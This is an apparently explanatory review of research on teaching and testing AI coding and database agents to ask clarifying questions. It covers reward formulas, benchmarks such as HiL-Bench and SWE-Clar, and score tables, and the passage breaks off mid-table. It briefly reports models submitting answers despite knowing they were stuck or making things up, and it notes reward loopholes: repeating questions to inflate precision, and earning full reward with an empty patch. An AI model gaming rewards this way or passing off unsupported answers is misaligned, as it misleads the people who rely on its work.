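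With only 100 tasks, either change in success could be due to chance. The increase in questions is much clearer, so the habit of asking carried over to longer work. The results on precise requests don't show that PPP made the model better at writing repairs, and the training may have made it slightly worse. A developer whose users usually write complete reports would gain little from this training, and might do better to train on more than one precise version of each task.

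### Other measures of effort

PPP relies on a language model to judge effort, but a developer can also count turns and words. Zeng and colleagues define the user's effort in a conversation as

C_effort = α · n/N + (1 − α − β) · min(1, ℓ_u/B_u) + β · min(1, ℓ_a/B_a),

where n is the number of user turns and N the maximum. The length of the user's messages is ℓ_u, that of the agent's is ℓ_a, and B_u and B_a are the corresponding limits. The weights α and β set the importance of each part. Zeng and colleagues multiply the total by 0.01 and subtract it from the task reward, so even the longest conversation loses only 0.01. In PPP, a single high-effort question loses 0.5.

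A penalty based on counting is easy to reproduce and includes the effort of reading long messages, but it misses work done outside the conversation. If the agent asks a developer which software update broke date parsing, the developer may spend an hour finding a three-word answer.

PPP does not penalize the interruption itself. An agent that asks ten low-effort questions, one after another, gets the same 0.05 bonus as an agent that asks one, unless the user's preference forbids it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of several tasks competing for one person's attention, with a penalty κ for each question the agent submits, because the notification interrupts the person, and a penalty η for each answer, because answering takes time. If κ is 0.02 and η is 0.01, ten easy questions have a total penalty of 0.30. Adding a penalty like κ to PPP would give the agent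 a reason to combine easy questions or leave out the least useful ones.

Sun and colleagues set their penalties by hand, but a developer could instead estimate them from people's choices. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, does this for extra turns and tool calls. It gives a successful attempt the score

U = exp(−(a · e_tool + b · e_turn)),

where e_tool and e_turn are the numbers of tool calls and user turns beyond what the task should need. The researchers fitted a and b to people's preferences between pairs of successful attempts at the same task. Both came out positive, so people disliked unnecessary tool calls as well as unnecessary turns. A task that really requires five questions incurs no penalty for them, which neither PPP nor a flat price guarantees. *RideWay* counts all extra turns equally, but a developer could use the same kind of comparison to estimate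 separate penalties for easy and demanding questions.

Effort may not be the best basis for penalizing questions, since the human ratings in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) correlated more strongly with whether questions were worth asking than with how much effort they took to read.

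## Rewarding questions that hit a known gap

A question that is easy for the user to answer can still be useless. When developers put the gaps in a task themselves, they know which questions are worth asking and can reward the agent for asking them. Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained an agent this way on HiL-Bench, a benchmark they released in April 2026.

### Planting the gaps

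HiL-Bench's 150 programming tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software issues. Its 150 database tasks come from BIRD, where the agent turns a plain-English question into a database query. Human experts planted 1,131 blockers in these tasks by editing the requests, the code, the databases and the accompanying documents.

| Type of blocker | Share | Programming example | Database example |
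|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | A parser needs a fallback value for failures, but nothing specifies one | The user wants "overcrowded" schools, but nothing defines the word |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | The code must handle part of a version number "appropriately", which could mean several things | The "early days of the platform" could be almost any period |
| Contradictory information | 22% | One requirement is to show only the strongest confidence rating, another is to keep them all | The patients must be both middle-aged and geriatric |

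Each blocker has one exact answer, which appears nowhere in the agent's files. The answer to one blocker must not reveal the answer to another. In the programming tasks, Trinh and colleagues also merged the project's change history into a single entry so that the agent could not find the answer in an earlier version. They rejected blockers that an experienced developer could resolve with a common default, such as three retries or port 8080.

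An agent that guesses instead of asking is therefore almost always wrong. The two checks described earlier enforce this by requiring that the reference models pass at most 5% of the time without asking, and that at least one pass close to 90% of the time when given every answer.

When Claude Opus 4.6 could not explore the database, it found fewer blockers, and the drop was largest for missing and ambiguous information. An agent may not realize that "overcrowded" has no definition until it has looked through the tables for one. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements are often in the request.

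The benchmark's ask action, ask_human, uses the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to decide whether a question targets a blocker and should get the stored answer. According to human labels, 97% of the questions Llama accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant questions, so an agent will sometimes ask a relevant question and get no answer.

Llama rejects questions that are too broad and matches each remaining question to at most one blocker, so an agent that asks about two gaps in one message gets only one answer. This makes scoring simple but favors asking many separate questions. In contrast, Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool lets an agent ask the user up to four questions in a single interruption.

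### Ask-F1

Ask-F1 combines two measures. Question precision, P, is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker. Blocker recall, C, is the share of the task's blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean,

Ask-F1 = 2PC / (P + C),

the same formula that Sun and colleagues applied to the functions an agent named.

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of the blockers by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 4/50 = 8%, so its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent cannot get a high score by asking about everything. If it had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would be 80%.

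When no question repeats an earlier one, the formula simplifies. For a task with k blockers, n questions and h hits,

Ask-F1 = 2h / (n + k).

The definition has a small flaw. A second question about a blocker that the agent has already resolved still counts as relevant, so an agent could raise its precision by repeating a good question. The tested models don't seem to have done this. On the database tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 2.4 relevant questions and resolved about 2.4 blockers per task.

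### Scores in April 2026

The table shows the percentage of tasks that four models solved within three attempts, first with every answer supplied and then with only the ask action. The remaining columns describe the questions the models asked.

| Model | Tasks | Answers supplied | Must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 | 1.0 |
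| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 | 2.7 |
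| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 4.7 |

The paper's text gives the best scores with the ask action as 38% for databases and 12% for programming, but its table lists 39.3% and 9.4%.

Success falls much further than recall because an agent normally has to resolve every blocker to pass. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in 14% of attempts and has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives less than 1%, but it achieved 17.3%, so it probably asked most of its good questions on a minority of tasks and almost none on the rest.

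Trinh and colleagues suggest that recall is lower in programming because models have learned so many common engineering patterns. A model that has seen thousands of parsers can supply a plausible fallback value and may not detect that nobody specified one. It has fewer learned patterns for guessing what "quick pit stops" means in a database question.

A higher Ask-F1 doesn't guarantee more solved tasks either. In the paper's longer list of ten models, GLM-5.1 solved 21% of all tasks with an Ask-F1 of 30%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20% with an Ask-F1 of 43%. GLM-5.1's questions were much less precise, but extra questions don't stop an agent from passing.

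### How each model family failed

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The two GPT models mostly failed by acting confidently on wrong beliefs. When asked about mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 searched for badges of any kind. In another task, it wrote a query using a database column that, according to the documentation, did not exist. Giving these models the ask action barely changed how they failed, because they seldom noticed that anything was missing.

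Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem but did not resolve it. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a short summary for general readers, reports that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", where an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up, Claude recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 45% comes from 20 runs on database tasks in which Claude had no way to ask for help. When it could ask, the figure was 40%, or eight of 20 runs.

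Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on the database tasks, but only about a third of them targeted a blocker. The ask action changed Gemini's behavior more than that of the other models. Without it, 28 of Gemini's 50 tool-use failures were runs that never took the critical step, such as executing the query. With it, 3 of 17 were. The share of tool-use failures caused by wrong inputs rose from 38% to 82%, and Trinh and colleagues conclude that asking prompted Gemini to act, but mostly incorrectly. However, the number of wrong-input failures fell from 19 to 14. Gemini's alignment failures rose from 22 to 35.

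Elfeki and colleagues conclude from these patterns that one model needs to learn to detect gaps, another to act on them, and a third to ask more precisely. But the patterns can change with the task and the software that runs the model. The models failed in more similar ways on the programming tasks. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published on 27 May, found that GPT-5.5 asked early in SWE-agent, the research software used for the main tests, but explored first in OpenAI's Codex.

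### Newer scores and what raises them

Scores have since risen quickly. On 22 October 2026, Scale Labs, the company's research site, listed Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.89% and GPT 6 Astra with 65.32%. On 5 December, the leaderboard of Trinh and colleagues still had Muse Wonder 1.0 first, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33% and Grok 4.7 with 76.00%. The margins of error are about four points, so the order of these three is uncertain.

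These numbers appear to be the percentage of all 300 tasks solved within three attempts, but they are not directly comparable with the paper's. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.33% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper, with no explanation of the difference. Comparisons within the leaderboard are safer, and they show a large improvement, from 38.33% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77.33% for Claude Fable 5.2. The improvement may not have been steady, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.33%, about six points below Claude Opus 4.7, though each score has a margin of error of almost six points.

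A higher pass rate could mean that newer models are better at judging when to ask, or only that they ask more. On HiL-Bench, asking more is nearly always right, because every task has at least three blockers. In the May follow-up, Trinh and colleagues told agents that they must ask and would fail the task otherwise. They also removed a clause that let agents skip a question if they could find the answer in the code, and added a second ask action beside the built-in one. With these changes, GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 53.3% of tasks, up from 7.3%, and asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5.

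GPT-5.5's score rose sevenfold between these two results without retraining, because the new instructions changed how readily it asked and the benchmark is full of gaps. A developer who gave the same instructions to an agent doing routine work would probably get many questions that the agent could answer by reading the code. The effect also varied between systems. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code rose only from 3% to 15% with the best instructions Trinh and colleagues found for it.

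### A reward for each blocker found

To train an agent, Trinh and colleagues replaced Ask-F1 with a shaped reward, because a single score at the end of a long rollout gives little guidance about individual questions. Each question q earns

r(q) = +0.3 if it targets a blocker that the agent has not yet resolved,
r(q) = −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a resolved one.

At the end, the agent also earns the share of the task's blockers that it found. The paper's appendix gives the total as the sum of the question rewards and this final term. For an agent with h hits and w wasted questions on a task with k blockers,

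R = h × (0.3 + 1/k) − 0.1w.

On a task with four blockers, each hit is therefore worth 0.55.

| What the agent does | Reward | Ask-F1 | Has every answer it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0 | No |
| Two hits, no wasted questions | 1.1 | 0.67 | No |
| Four hits, twelve wasted questions | 1.0 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Four hits, no wasted questions | 2.2 | 1.00 | Yes |

The agents in the middle two rows earn almost the same reward, although one asked two questions and the other sixteen. The first has a clearly higher Ask-F1, but a user who mainly wants a correct result would prefer the second, because only it can complete the task.

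The reward and Ask-F1 differ in how likely a hit must be for another question to raise the score. With four blockers, a question raises the expected reward whenever its chance of a hit is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%, no matter how many questions the agent has already wasted. It raises Ask-F1 only if that chance is more than half the current Ask-F1, so an agent at 0.67 would need at least 33%. Training on this reward can therefore produce an agent that asks five wasted questions for every hit.

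A larger penalty would bring the two closer but could stop the agent from learning to ask. If only one in five of an untrained agent's questions hits a blocker, each question earns 0.03 on average. With a penalty of 0.3 per wasted question, each would instead lose 0.13 on average, so the agent would do better not to ask. A developer could start with the small penalty and raise it once the agent's questions have improved.

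The paper also sets the final term to zero when the agent finds no blockers. This condition has no effect, because the share of blockers found is already zero in that case. It is meant to keep the agent from learning never to ask, but the reward for hits is what encourages the agent to ask.

### No reward for finishing the task

The formula has no term for task success, so an agent that asked the four right questions and then submitted an empty patch would receive the full 2.2, the same as one that used the answers to write perfect code.

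Rewarding hits helps train a model that usually fails. Trinh and colleagues started with a model that solved about 1% of the programming tasks in three attempts, so an outcome reward would have given it almost nothing to learn from. A good question also earns its 0.3 even if the model then makes a careless mistake. In the date-parsing example, asking which dates fail would earn the same reward in the routine repair as in the hard one, as long as the gap was on the list.

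This reward gives the agent no incentive to use what it learns. A developer could add 1 for a correct result. An agent with four hits and twelve wasted questions would then get 2.0 if it completed the task, while an agent with two hits that failed the task would stay at 1.1. *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewards questions based on whether they are relevant to the task and whether the user could answer them, so it also accounts for users who don't know everything.

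Rewarding hits also requires a complete list of blockers. If an agent asks about a real problem that the annotators missed, it loses 0.1 reward. Six rounds of human review can produce such a list for a few hundred tasks, but ordinary requests don't come with one.

### Training Qwen3-32B

Trinh and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, one on 120 database tasks and the other on 120 programming tasks. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then tested both versions on 30 other tasks of each kind, with Llama still answering the questions.

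A chart in *HiL Bench*, Scale AI's own copy of the paper, gives the results as percentages.

| Measure | Test tasks | Before training | Trained on the other kind | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1 | Database | 18 | 30 | 46 |
| Ask-F1 | Programming | 4 | 12 | 21 |
| Solved within three attempts | Database | 11 | – | 24 |
| Solved within three attempts | Programming | 1 | – | 7 |

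Training on the same kind of task raised both precision and recall. After training, the model's Ask-F1 on database tasks was about equal to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44.5%, although Gemini's figure covers all 150 tasks. On programming tasks, its score was still below those of all four models tested in April. Pass rates also rose, even though the reward didn't include them. This makes sense because an agent can hardly pass without the answers.

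With 30 test tasks, a pass-rate gain of 13 points is about four more tasks solved, and a gain of six points is about two, so either gain could be due to chance. The pass rates are presumably averages over repeated runs, since a single run on 30 tasks can't produce a score of 1%. The Ask-F1 results are more reliable because each test set contains more than 100 blockers and the increases are large.

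Training on one kind of task also helped with the other, though a little less than half as much as training on that other kind directly. The database agent saw no programming tasks during this training, yet its Ask-F1 on them rose from 4% to 12%. That is still a low score. With four blockers per task, an agent would get about the same by asking one question per task and asking about a blocker 30% of the time.

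### Whether the agent learned a general skill

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model "learns to detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it" rather than learning separate rules for databases and code. The transfer rules out the narrowest explanation, that the agent memorized facts about databases or stock questions about column names. But the transfer could have simpler explanations than a general sense of when to ask.

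The agent may mainly have learned to ask more often. Suppose 30% of its questions hit a new blocker, both before and after training, on tasks with four blockers. If it goes from one question per task to six, its Ask-F1 rises from 12% to 36% with no improvement in judgment. Precision also improved, so more frequent asking cannot be the whole explanation, but it could account for much of the gain in a model that rarely asked before. The habit of asking more often would also transfer to any other task with the same ask action.

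The higher precision could come from learning what a planted blocker looks like. The blockers in both domains followed the same rules, and the same model, Llama, judged the questions. An agent that learned to look for undefined words and conflicting requirements, and to ask about them one at a time in the form Llama accepts, would improve on both kinds of task. This skill is useful, and real requests contain such gaps too. But the experiment doesn't show that the skill would carry over to gaps that other people designed, such as the duplicate workout notes in AppWorld-UL, or to gaps that nobody planted.

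More importantly, HiL-Bench has no tasks in which the agent should ask no questions. Ask-F1 would be undefined on such a task, since recall would be zero divided by zero. A model could therefore do well in both training and testing by asking on every task.

*Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, shows why agents should also be tested on fully specified tasks. An instruction that encouraged questions made agents ask more on ambiguous tasks, but also on fully specified ones, where they mostly asked about style, information they already had or matters outside the task. If only ambiguous tasks had been tested, this would have looked like better judgment. An instruction that discouraged questions reduced needless ones but also made agents miss real ambiguities.

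*CLEAT* (2026) compared training methods on a mix of vague and complete instructions. Methods that asked at similar rates on the vague instructions could differ substantially in how often they made the right decision across the whole set. The paper's own method asked on 85.6% of the vague instructions and decided correctly on 83.95% of the whole set.

An untrained model can also ask unnecessary questions while failing to ask necessary ones. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out which of several candidates a speaker meant. Before training, it asked a question in 51.9% of the clear cases and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Training it to ask more would have fixed only the second problem. One training method tested produced a model that asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the clear ones, so training can reinforce both asking and not asking, at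 least in a task this simple.

Trinh and colleagues already have the tasks for such a test, because they ran the other models on versions with every answer supplied. If the trained Qwen3-32B asked few questions on those versions and many on the originals, this would be good evidence that it had learned to recognize a gap. If it asked about as many on both, the training would have taught it to ask whether or not anything was missing. The same versions could also go into the training set, where the existing penalty of 0.1 per irrelevant question would discourage the agent from asking when it already has every answer.

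## Coding agents and the simulated issue author

Many experiments on asking questions use software issues, the bug reports and feature requests that people post in a project's public tracker. Tests can show objectively whether a fix works. In SWE-bench and the benchmarks built on it, some tests fail on the original code and pass after the maintainers' fix, and others pass both before and after. An agent resolves the issue if its patch makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others.

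An issue's author also knows things that the repository does not contain, such as the exact error message, the version they were running or the output they expected. Developers have long had to ask for these facts. *Information Needs in Bug Reports* (Breu, Premraj and colleagues, 2010) analyzed the questions people asked in 600 bug reports from the Mozilla and Eclipse projects.

Tests can still reject a correct repair. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that calls a function named `estimate_battery_level_percentage`. The test failed an agent that had written the same conversion under the name `voltage_to_percent`. No reasonable question would have prevented this, so a failed test does not always mean the agent should have asked one.

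### Ambig-SWE

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, first posted in February 2025) introduced the design that most later work follows. The paper and its benchmark are now called Ambig-SWE. GPT-4o shortened each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, under instructions to convey the general problem without the details needed to solve it. On average, the short versions kept 8.5% of the specific names in the originals. One short version mentions a method that fails on byte input in Python 3, without naming the method.

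The benchmark compares three conditions.

| Condition | What the agent receives | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | The short version | None |
| Interaction | The short version | Required, in at most three exchanges |
| Full | The original issue and the developers' discussion of it | None |

In the Interaction condition, GPT-4o plays the issue's author. It has the original issue, the developers' discussion, and the paths of the files that need changing. If it cannot find an answer there, it replies that it doesn't have that information. In the byte-input case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked which method was failing, and the simulated author named Header.fromstring.

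The paper's headline result, an improvement of "up to 74%", is Claude 3.5 Haiku's relative gain over the Hidden condition. The published breakdown implies that Haiku resolved about 28% of the issues when it asked questions, and therefore about 16% in the Hidden condition and 35% in the Full condition. The gain is thus about 12 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds of the drop caused by shortening the issues.

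Vijayvargiya and colleagues also report that the two Claude models reached 80% of their Full score by asking questions, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. These percentages overstate how much the questions helped, because Haiku reached almost half of its Full score without asking any.

Some of the gain came from file paths, which an ordinary issue author would rarely know. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 59.5% of the issues for which it obtained a path and 37.9% of the rest. The agents chose when to ask for a path, so the two groups of issues may differ in other ways. But when DeepSeek-V2 asked questions and didn't get a path, it did worse than in the Hidden condition, so its other questions apparently didn't help.

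### Noticing a gap, asking about it and using the answer

The Interaction condition forces the agent to ask, so it does not test whether the agent notices that something is missing. To test this, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either the short or the original version of an issue, made questions optional, and recorded whether the agent asked one within its first three turns. They tried three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. The table shows the results for the middle prompt, which told agents to check carefully that they had all the key information.

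| Model | Asked about a complete issue | Did not ask about a short issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% | 9% |

Although the short issues were obviously incomplete, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably tell them from the full ones, with 84% of its decisions correct. Haiku hardly ever asked questions, and Llama nearly always did. DeepSeek-V2 asked less when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly, and it failed to ask about 31%, 83% and 94% of the short issues under the three prompts. When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any.

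All four models date from 2024, but the problem persisted in some later ones. Qwen3 Coder often skipped its questions even when the prompt required them, so the researchers added a phase in which it could only ask questions. *CONTRA* (October 2026) reports that coding agents that decide for themselves when to ask still often miss necessary questions. An older method, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs for the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently. It finds more gaps but asks many unnecessary questions.

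To measure what the agents learned by asking, Vijayvargiya and colleagues turned the text of the short issue into a vector P that represents its meaning, and the same text with the author's answers added into a vector Q. The information gained is

1 − (P · Q) / (‖P‖ ‖Q‖),

which is 0 if the answers add nothing new. Llama scored 0.101, partly because it asked general questions such as whether there was a known workaround. The other three scored between 0.135 and 0.142.

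DeepSeek-V2 had the highest information gain of the four models but reached only 59% of its Full score, compared with 80% for the Claude models. Its main weakness in this condition was therefore probably in using the answers. This evidence is indirect because the measure counts any new content as a gain, whether or not it helps with the repair.

### CLARITI and the value of each kind of fact

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, April 2026) presented CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that only writes questions. It asks them once, before a separate coding agent starts work, and the agent receives the answers along with the issue. Because the coding agent is separate, researchers can compare questions without changing its programming ability. Sun and colleagues' PPP instead trained the coding agent itself to ask.

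To decide what CLARITI should ask about, the researchers studied 112 issues that experts had marked as badly underspecified and sorted the missing facts into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified three times, leaving out different categories each time. The coding agent, Seed-OSS-36B, resolved 23.7% of a sample of 700 rewrites, compared with 43.8% when it had the complete issues.

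The researchers next trained a statistical model to predict success from the categories present, and calculated each category's Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction from adding that category, over every possible order of adding the categories. Suppose the model predicts a 20% success rate when an issue includes neither the error nor the expected behavior, 36% with only the error, 24% with only the expected behavior, and 44% with both. The error adds 16 points when it is added first and 20 when it is added second, so its value is 18 points. The expected behavior adds 4 points when it is added first and 8 when it is added second, so its value is 6 points. The two values add up to the full 24-point increase from 20% to 44%.

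The table gives the results, scaled to add up to 1.

| Category | Example of a missing fact | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | Where the program crashes | 0.340 |
| Implementation details | Which function to change, and how | 0.184 |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 0.163 |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 0.143 |
| Expected behavior | The correct return value | 0.105 |
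| External references | The contents of a linked document | 0.065 |

It makes sense that error information ranks first, since a crash report often names the file and line where the program failed. But the confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig treat the order as only a trend. The weights also come from absolute values, so a category that misled the agent would get the same weight as one that helped it by the same amount.

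The researchers argue that issue authors most often leave out facts that matter less, so a model should not simply ask about whatever is usually missing. However, the paper's table lists error information as missing from 65% of the 112 issues and expected behavior from 33%, while its text reverses the two figures. If the table is correct, error information is both the most valuable category and the one most often missing, and much of this argument fails.

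### What an author can answer

A question about an important fact is useless if the issue author doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig had GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano write questions about 500 shortened issues, and GPT-5 sorted the questions into three groups. A question is answerable if the original issue contains the answer but the shortened version does not, redundant if the shortened version already contains it, and unanswerable if neither version contains it.

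Answerable questions tended to ask for something the author could see or copy, such as a crash report, a version number or a ten-line example. Unanswerable ones often concerned the program's inner workings, such as the order in which its components run. The differences were statistically significant but small. When the models asked more questions, a smaller share were answerable and the success rate stopped rising.

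Under this definition, an issue's author knows exactly what is written in the original issue. A real author could run a command or try another version to answer a question classed as unanswerable. They might also have forgotten a detail they had written down.

### Training CLARITI

The supervised stage trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples that paired shortened issues with suitable questions. DeepSeek-V3 made the examples by removing facts from real issues and turning each gap into a question. The researchers discarded questions that mentioned something found only in the complete issue, since a model given the short version would have no basis for asking them. After this stage, the model still asked about facts it already had and reused generic questions.

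GRPO training on another 1,000 issues then used the reward

r = ¼ (r_new + r_diverse + r_answerable + r_relevant).

Here r_new is the share of questions that the short issue does not already answer, and r_diverse is the share that do not closely resemble other questions in the same set or in sets for other issues. The term r_answerable is the share that the complete issue answers, and r_relevant is the average importance of the categories asked about. Qwen3-32B judged all four.

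A set of questions that fails one check earns no reward and skips the rest, so the order of the checks matters. Without the earlier check for known facts, a question about a fact already in the short issue would pass as answerable, since the complete issue also contains that fact. In training, the model first stopped asking about known facts, then asked less generic questions, and only later improved at asking answerable and relevant ones.

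None of the four terms measures whether the coding agent resolves the issue. Testing that would require a complete repair attempt of up to 30 steps for every set of questions in training, which the researchers considered too resource-intensive. Each term is also an average, so the reward doesn't directly penalize the number of questions or credit the model for filling more gaps.

### Matching GPT-5 with fewer questions

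The test used 250 shortened issues, with the same coding agent throughout.

| Source of the questions | Issues resolved | Questions per issue | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI, supervised stage only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
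| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| No questions, but the complete issue | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI resolved about as many issues as GPT-5 (three more) and asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered three-quarters of the drop in score caused by shortening the issues. The paper's higher figure of 88% is CLARITI's score as a percentage of the score on complete issues, and an agent that asked nothing would already reach 54% on that measure.

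Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gain. After the supervised stage, the model asked only 1.5 questions per issue and resolved barely more issues than an agent that received no answers. Reinforcement learning then doubled the number of questions.

CLARITI also asked about different things, with 26.4% of its questions concerning error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. In one issue about unwanted spaces in PDF files, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked the issue's author, among other things, to work out whether the spaces came from the text or from the typesetting program's own spacing, which few authors could do.

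Even so, only about 1.1 of CLARITI's three questions per issue were answerable, compared with about 1.9 of GPT-5's five. GPT-5 got more answers but did not resolve more issues, which supports the idea that some facts matter much more than others.

The contribution of each part of the reward is less clear. Without the answerability reward, the success rate fell almost to the level of asking no questions, and the researchers conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent. But GPT-5 Nano had a slightly lower share of answerable questions than this version of CLARITI and still resolved 29.6% of the issues, so something else must explain part of the drop.

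The experiment also does not test the decision whether to ask, since every test issue had missing information. In one case CLARITI asked no questions, while GPT-5's questions were all unanswerable and GPT-5 Nano's were all redundant. A single case does not show how often CLARITI would ask no questions about complete issues. Because CLARITI reads only the issue, it has trouble with gaps that are apparent only from the code.

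### SWE-Clar

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) moved from repairing existing code to building new software for a client. Its 100 tasks come from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000 in total. The agent gets an incomplete request and a folder of starting materials. It questions a simulated client, decides when to stop, and then writes the software without further help.

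GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client and has the complete requirements. A second copy of the model checks each reply before the agent sees it. This copy sent back 561 of 4,418 replies for revision. About 300 of those were wrong, and without the check the agents would have built some of their software on them.

When the agent finishes asking questions, Li and colleagues copy the conversation into two separate runs. In one, the agent writes the software, which must pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers about five questions on what the client wants, and a partly correct answer gets half credit. The runs are separate so that these test questions don't give the agent hints for writing the software.

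The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's results for 512 individual requirements. It shows how many of the requirements that failed their tests were ones the agent had explained correctly in the other run.

| Model | Tasks passed | Score on requirement questions | Failed requirements it had explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 51% |
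| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 41% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 45% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 34% |

GPT-6 Astra could explain about two-thirds of the requirements it failed to meet, so better questions would have helped little with those. The two weakest models could explain about one-third of theirs, so they had misunderstood or only partly understood most of the requirements they failed to meet.

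In one such failure, Luna correctly wrote that its program should reject malformed records but accept an empty history. But its code converted every input to a list before checking it, which turned one kind of malformed record into a valid empty history.

The agents also stopped asking too early. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. Once the client had fully disclosed a requirement, the agents explained it wrongly only 3–6% of the time and incompletely another 2–15%. Failing to obtain the facts was therefore a much bigger problem than misunderstanding them, though agents could infer some requirements from the starting materials.

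Li and colleagues also tested two models with no client, and again with all the requirements supplied. Luna passed 6% of the tasks with no client, 49% after asking and 75% with everything supplied. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking helped a lot, but a model that learned every requirement by asking would have gained roughly another 26 to 32 points and still failed 25% to 29% of the tasks.

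### UserSWE

In UserSWE, also from October 2026, the agent repairs software over several turns and a simulated user responds to each attempt. Wu and colleagues built 72 tasks from 42 repositories. Fifty contain one issue and allow up to five turns, while the other 22 contain two linked issues and allow up to eight. Tests run after every turn. If they fail and the agent has asked a question, the user answers it. Otherwise, the user raises the most serious remaining problem.

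The simulated user's style also changes during the conversation. Suppose an export gives dates one day early because the program converts the time zone twice. One kind of user describes the problem exactly and suspects the time zone, while another says that the export looks off and blames the template. Wu and colleagues defined the styles by combining two levels of clarity with four kinds of opinion about the cause, one of which is having no opinion. They used 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant to estimate how often developers switch between styles. Each task has a fixed sequence of styles, so every agent meets the same user on that task.

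An agent that succeeds after k turns out of a possible K scores

(K + 1 − k) / K,

and one that fails scores 0. A turn in which the agent does not edit any code counts as half a turn. With a limit of five, a correct patch on the first turn scores 1, a question followed by a correct patch scores 0.9, and a wrong patch followed by a correct one scores 0.8.

This scoring can favor guessing. Suppose an answer or a correction always leads to a correct patch. An agent whose guess is right 60% of the time then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 by guessing and 0.9 by asking. Asking first scores higher only when the guess is right less than half the time.

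Wu and colleagues tested eleven agents. The table shows the four with the highest scores and the one with the lowest.

| Agent | Resolved in 1 turn | Within 2 | Within 4 | Within 8 | Average score |
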